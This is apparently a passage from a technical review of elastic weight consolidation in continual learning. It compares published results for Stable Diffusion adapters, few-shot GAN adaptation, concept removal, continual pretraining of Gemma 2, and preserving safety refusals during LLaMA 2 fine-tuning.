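Jha, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Your Own Secrets*, report the clearest gains on a diffusion model. They taught Stable Diffusion one concept after another, from 4 to 20 photographs each. Like Smith and colleagues, they changed only the cross-attention matrices that process the prompt. They used a rank-16 LoRA adapter, which has 0.09% as many weights as the U-Net. They kept training the same adapter on each new concept, while online EWC penalized changes to its entries. The penalty strength was 1,000,000 throughout.

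They used four sequences: six varied concepts (such as a sofa, a toy panda and a pair of sunglasses), ten waterfalls, nine household objects and ten celebrity faces. They tuned their settings only on the six varied concepts, so the other three sequences test those settings on new data. The table gives the final MMD (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three runs. The values are far larger than those of Smith and colleagues for similar tests, so they are comparable only with each other.

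| Method | Share of U-Net trained | Six concepts | Waterfalls | Household objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion (frozen model) | 0% | 185.7 | 95.1 | – | – |
| Custom Diffusion, merged | 2.23% | 121.9 | 249.9 | 187.4 | 219.8 |
| Custom Diffusion with EWC | 2.23% | 121.0 | 250.8 | – | – |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.09% | 176.4 | 92.6 | 132.6 | 308.2 |
| C-LoRA | 0.09% | 117.2 | 68.8 | 105.7 | 101.0 |
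| LoRA with EWC | 0.09% | 105.1 | 44.5 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| LoRA with EWC and classifier scores | 0.09% | 102.8 | 38.4 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| The same, plus distillation | 0.09% | 94.1 | 36.1 | 78.3 | 91.7 |

Adding EWC to the adapter lowered the MMD by 33% to 69%. The adapter with EWC also beat the frozen model on both sequences that included a frozen model. EWC had failed to do this when Smith and colleagues applied it to the full cross-attention matrices.

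The two Custom Diffusion rows are nearly identical, but they reveal little about the penalty's effect because the version without EWC trained separate weights for each concept and merged them at the end, while the version with EWC trained in sequence. EWC on the adapter did far better than EWC on the full matrices, especially on waterfalls (44.5 against 250.8). This comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of the number of weights either, because the adapter's learning rate was 100 times higher.

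Jha and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. Their figures for backward transfer, the change in MMD on old concepts since the model learned them, don't fit the rest of the table. Merged Custom Diffusion has a final average MMD of 146 over six concepts, so the average rise on the five old ones can't exceed 1.2 times that, or about 175. The reported rise is 273. Either the two columns use different scales or one of them contains an error, so the final MMD is the safer guide.

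### Using the generator as a classifier

Jha and colleagues also changed how EWC measures each weight's importance. The ordinary method uses the gradient of the denoising loss for the concept the model has just learned. They added a term that depends on how well the model can tell that concept from others.

A text-conditioned diffusion model can act as a classifier without any extra training. Take a noisy photograph, ask the model to predict the noise once for each candidate prompt, and see which prompt gives the smallest error. If $e_i$ is the average squared error with concept $c_i$ in the prompt, the diffusion-classifier scores are

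$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{-e_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 for "cat", "dog" and "teddy" give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1.

After learning concept $n$, they compute the importances from the squared gradients of

$$L_{\text{imp}} = e_n - \delta \log p(c_n \mid x) + \delta \sum_{i \neq n} \log p(c_i \mid x)$$

with $\delta = 0.5$. The second term falls as the model becomes surer of the right concept, and the third falls as it rules out the others. A weight therefore counts as important if it affects either the noise prediction or the distinction between concepts. All the photographs come from the new concept, and earlier concepts enter only through their prompts, so the method stores no old images.

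The full calculation would need many passes through the network, since reliable scores usually take over 100 random timesteps per prompt. Jha and colleagues used one timestep at a time and relied on averaging over many training images to reduce the noise. They also compared only five concepts at once: the new one, a generic one from pretraining and three random earlier ones. The method was still slow, taking 5.3 seconds per step with six concepts, compared with 0.8 for C-LoRA.

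The classifier scores lowered the MMD on all four sequences, by 2% to 14%. According to the paper's text, the scores also improved backward transfer by 3.19 points on the six varied concepts, but in its table backward transfer worsened by that amount, from −99.34 to −102.53.

The evidence given that the new importances are better is that the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix increased, but adding terms to a loss before squaring its gradients often has that effect. With the penalty coefficient fixed at 1,000,000, larger importances also make the penalty stronger, which could account for part of the gain. The mixed loss also does not correspond to any single likelihood, so the result is more a score for ranking weights than an estimate of the Fisher information.

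Their best version added a short distillation phase after each concept. This phase trains the adapter to match the noise predictions and classifier scores of two earlier versions, one that has just learned the new concept and one chosen at random from the older concepts. The inputs are the new concept's photographs, a poor choice according to the previous section. Distillation without EWC was unreliable, with a worse MMD than no protection on the six varied concepts (198.5) but a better one on waterfalls (73.2). Combining distillation with EWC and the classifier scores gave the lowest MMD on every sequence except faces.

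### The penalty in C-LoRA

C-LoRA, the method that Smith and colleagues proposed, adds a new adapter for each concept and penalizes it for changing entries that earlier adapters have already changed. They chose it partly to avoid storing an extra copy of the original weights, as EWC does. Write $\Delta_t = B_t A_t$ for the change that task $t$ makes to a weight matrix. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \Big\lVert\, \Big|\sum_{s<t} \Delta_s\Big| \odot \Delta_t \,\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_{s<t} \Delta_{s,ij}\Big)^2 \Delta_{t,ij}^2$$

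where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Written out on the right, it has the same form as EWC's penalty, with the square of an entry's total past change in place of its Fisher value. If earlier tasks moved an entry by 0.5, moving it by another 0.2 costs 0.01. If they moved it by only 0.01, the same step costs 0.000004.

The method scores the weights without a pass through the data, but it assumes that a weight matters in proportion to how far it has moved. A weight that was already right for an old concept, and so never moved, gets no protection. Changes in opposite directions also cancel, so a weight that one task raised by 0.5 and the next lowered by 0.5 counts as untouched, although both tasks may depend on it.

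Jha and colleagues found a more serious weakness, which is that the penalty drives the adapter's weights towards zero. Training can lower the penalty by avoiding changes to the entries that earlier tasks used, or by making every change smaller. A low-rank adapter has far fewer adjustable numbers than the matrix has entries, so it can't change each entry independently. Shrinking every change is therefore easier than avoiding particular entries.

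This explains why C-LoRA learns less and less as concepts accumulate. Jha and colleagues also blame it for the loss of the first concept, which the model learns without any penalty, but that is less clear. In the formula from Smith and colleagues, the earlier changes are fixed, so the penalty can shrink only the newest one, and shrinking it does not harm the first concept. Jha and colleagues wrote their own version of C-LoRA, which may behave differently. They tried adding a sparsity penalty during the first concept to leave more entries free, but the problem moved to the second.

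On a sequence of 50 concepts, C-LoRA fell behind EWC on the adapter as the number of concepts grew. In sample images, C-LoRA had lost the first concept and could not learn the fiftieth. EWC with classifier scores performed best after about the thirty-fifth concept. Smith and colleagues had found that C-LoRA did better than EWC, but they applied EWC to the full cross-attention matrices.

### Protecting the product, not the factors

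Penalizing the entries of $A$ and $B$ separately can discourage updates that don't change the model, because the model uses only the product of the two matrices. Suppose one entry of the weight change is $ba$, with $b = 2$ and $a = 3$, and the product has a Fisher value of 1. The separate Fisher values are then 9 for $b$ and 4 for $a$. If training moves the entries to $b = 3$ and $a = 2$, the product is still 6 and the model is unchanged, but the sum of squared changes weighted by importance is 13.

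*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* solves this by computing importance for the full weight matrix and penalizing the product:

$$L = L_t + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, (BA)_{ij}^2$$

After each task, the method adds $BA$ to the base weights, updates one running total of the Fisher values and starts a fresh adapter, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The experiments used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. One class-incremental test, on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, compared several ways of computing importance. Stability is the share of each task's best accuracy that the network kept, and plasticity is the network's accuracy on each new task relative to that of a network fine-tuned on that task alone.

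| Importance measured on | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (LoRA, no penalty) | 83.0% | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| Full weights, once in advance | 83.9% | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| $A$ and $B$ separately | 86.4% | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Full matrix of changes | 87.9% | 94.5 | 98.0 |

Protecting the product of $A$ and $B$ preserved the old tasks as well as protecting each factor separately did, and it restricted new learning less. Jha and colleagues computed importance for $A$ and $B$ separately, so protecting the product might improve their results.

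The gains held on three other datasets: DomainNet (images in six styles), ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often mislabel). The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | LoRA, no penalty | LoRA with EWC | Best other low-rank method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
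| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 65.0 |

EWC closed about half of the gap to joint training on the first three datasets and about four-fifths on ImageNet-A. These tests are class-incremental, as was split MNIST, where EWC scored no better than plain fine-tuning. A penalty strength of 10 million worked well on all four datasets, and raising the strength from 10 to 10 billion gradually made the network more stable and less plastic. With the exact Fisher, computed on 500 images, the best strength was 100 times smaller and accuracy was slightly higher (88.3%).

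According to the paper, the result on ImageNet-R is weaker because of the variety of artistic styles, and the Fisher estimate will probably become less accurate over long sequences. The tests used classifiers, so they show that EWC suits low-rank adaptation of pretrained models, but not that it suits image generation.

### Adapting a GAN to ten pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation*, used EWC to preserve a generator's variety, such as its range of poses and expressions, while changing the style of its images. They started from a StyleGAN trained on a large collection of real faces and adapted it to, for example, emoji faces or one artist's portraits, using ten examples or fewer. By design, the adapted model no longer generated photographs of real faces.

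Fisher information is calculated by differentiating a likelihood, which a GAN doesn't have, and a GAN's training objective keeps changing because the discriminator learns too. Li and colleagues therefore froze the discriminator, generated faces, and treated the discriminator's classification loss on them as the negative log-likelihood. The resulting Fisher values were much higher in the last layer than in the earlier ones. In a separate experiment, they adapted a small face generator to about 80,000 emoji, enough that overfitting was not a concern. Consistent with the Fisher values, the last layer's weights changed the least, which suggests that those weights are equally useful for both kinds of face.

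Without the penalty, the weights moved away within a few hundred steps, and the model generated near copies of its ten examples. With the penalty, the weights drifted slowly and then settled, and the model produced new images in the target style. The table compares the method with two others that also adapt a pretrained GAN. LPIPS here measures how different the generated images look from each other, so higher is better. The last column shows how often people mistook a generated image for a real one when they saw the two side by side.

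| Method | FID | LPIPS | People fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics adaptation (BSA) | 105.6 | 0.15 | 5% |
| MineGAN | 86.4 | 0.21 | 31% |
| EWC | 74.9 | 0.40 | 48% |

EWC's lead over MineGAN in FID shrank from 18 points with one training example to 12 with ten and 3 with 10,000. The penalty mainly prevents overfitting, and a large dataset does that by itself. Li and colleagues also assume that the old and new images have much in common, as photographs and cartoons of faces do.

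This success shows that EWC can transfer useful structure between related image collections, even when the whole generator is trained. It doesn't contradict the failures in earlier sections, because those tests measured how well a generator could reproduce old images.

### Removing a concept

EWC can also help make a model forget one thing on purpose while it keeps the rest. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, wanted to remove a concept, such as a celebrity or nudity, from an image generator without access to its training data. They split that data into a part to forget, $D_f$, and a part to remember, $D_r$, and rearranged the Bayes' rule behind EWC:

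$$\log p(\theta \mid D_r) = \log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) - \log p(D_f \mid \theta) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right describes the existing model, which learned from both parts, so EWC's quadratic penalty around the current weights can approximate it. The second term rewards weights that make the unwanted images unlikely. In principle, the network should unlearn those images while staying close to its old weights. The Fisher values come from the model's own generated images.

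This didn't work by itself, for two reasons. The objective contained no examples of the concepts the model was meant to keep, so the model gradually lost its ability to generate them. These models also optimize only a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls. In a test on a small generator of handwritten digits, the direct approach failed to remove the zeros and damaged the other digits.

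Heng and Soh fixed the first problem with generative replay, adding images of the other concepts that the model had generated before training. For the second, they trained the model to produce something else when asked for the unwanted concept. Given random pixels as the replacement for zeros, the digit model stopped drawing zeros and still drew the other digits. In Stable Diffusion, the user can choose a more natural replacement. The final loss has three parts:

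$$L = L_{\text{replacement}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 + L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model. They applied it to diffusion models trained on small photographs as well as to Stable Diffusion.

Even when the model only had to remove a concept, the penalty couldn't protect the remaining concepts without replay. Removing a concept should be easier than learning one, because the model can already generate everything it needs to keep and only one prompt has to change its meaning. Wang and colleagues similarly found that their rank-1 penalty helped mostly when combined with replayed images.

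### Language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all two billion weights of Google's language model Gemma 2 while it trained on Lithuanian web pages. They wanted the model to improve in Lithuanian without losing its general knowledge or its English. They computed the Fisher values on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, because Gemma's original training data wasn't available.

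Without the penalty, accuracy fell sharply on seven benchmarks and was often below the original model's even in Lithuanian. With it, the model kept its English performance on all seven and improved in Lithuanian on five. Retaining grade-school mathematics required a penalty strength above a million, higher than for the other skills, probably because the web pages contained hardly any mathematics.

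Šliogeris and colleagues report that EWC penalty strengths between 100 and 100 billion are useful, and that above this range the model hardly learned anything. They tested only 0, 100, 1,000, a million, a billion and a trillion, so learning stops somewhere between a billion and a trillion, and the exact figure of 100 billion has little support. Even so, the useful range is much wider than any in the image-generator tests. They compared EWC with no other method, and they used MMLU both to calculate the Fisher information and as one of the seven benchmarks.

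EWC has been less reliable at preserving safety training. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning a model on a customer's data can weaken those refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. They used a LoRA adapter to fine-tune the seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2 language model on mathematics problems, film reviews or programming. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, then its percentage score on the new task.

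| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Replay with stored outputs (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC was too weak on mathematics, where the model still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and too strong on programming, where the model lost more than half of its score. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings fixed across tasks. If those settings included the penalty strength, no single value would suit both tasks, because lowering it would help programming but make safety on mathematics even worse.

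LwF did much better. This version penalized changes in the activations of the network's last hidden layer on the customer's data and used no stored safety examples. It failed when the customer's data contained many harmful examples. With 20% harmful data in the mathematics set, the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests, against 3.5% with replay. LwF's results for 10% harmful data look good, but five of the six figures are identical to those for clean data, which suggests a copying error. Replay, which used 250 to 500 stored safety examples, did best overall.

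According to *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), most defences applied during fine-tuning constrain only the weights, without accounting for how updates change the network's activations. The contrast between EWC and LwF on clean data fits that criticism.

### Testing the explanations

The table sets the cases in which EWC helped beside some in which it didn't.

| Test | Weights trained | Starting point | Effect of EWC |
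|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, six concepts with VeRA | 0.0086% of the U-Net | Stable Diffusion | None, or slightly worse |
| Jha and colleagues, six concepts with LoRA | 0.09% of the U-Net | Stable Diffusion | MMD 40% lower |
| Smith and colleagues, ten faces | 2.23% of the U-Net | Stable Diffusion | MMD 40% lower |
| Li and colleagues, ten pictures | Whole generator | GAN trained on faces | More variety, less copying |
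| Šliogeris and colleagues, Lithuanian | Whole model | Gemma 2 | English kept |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven image datasets | Whole model | Random weights | No clear gain on diffusion models |

EWC helped when all of Gemma 2 or a whole GAN was training, so the table doesn't support the explanation that the penalty works when few weights can change. The VeRA test is also evidence against it. VeRA is a variant of LoRA that freezes its two matrices at random values, shares them across layers and trains only two scaling vectors per layer. On the six varied concepts, adding EWC worsened VeRA's MMD from 95.7 to 98.3. Jha and colleagues say that EWC improved the sample images, but VeRA scored worse with it on four of their five measures of quality and forgetting. Even without a penalty, VeRA beat LoRA with EWC (105.1). Training very few weights may limit forgetting directly, leaving little for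 a penalty to prevent.

The results on language models might have a different cause. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, which is a form of classification. The derivation of the Fisher information therefore applies to it directly, and the set of options doesn't grow with each new task, as it does in class-incremental learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because EWC also helped with diffusion models and GANs, which don't predict labels, and the safety experiment gave poor results on a model that does.

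Similar tasks don't guarantee success either. Jha and colleagues' gains were larger on faces and waterfalls (69% and 52%) than on mixed concepts and household objects (40% and 33%), but this may only mean that similar concepts overwrite each other more, so a penalty has more forgetting to prevent. Zhang and colleagues also kept each sequence within one kind of object (flowers, birds or cars), and EWC improved their diffusion models little or not at all.

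The evidence best fits the explanation that weight penalties help when the generator starts out strong, because a good solution is then more likely to lie close to the old weights. A model that can already draw faces needs only a small change to draw one more, whereas a network that has learned only shirts and trousers must learn a great deal to draw bags. The starting model needn't be huge: Heng and Soh's digit generator was small, but it had learned all ten digits together before they trained it to forget one. The safety results show that a strong start isn't enough by itself.

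The studies with pretrained generators also used fewer images and shorter training, which would keep the weights close to their old values with or without pretraining. Separating these causes would require training the same diffusion model on half of the classes together, then adding the rest in groups, with and without EWC, for as long as in the tests that started from random weights.
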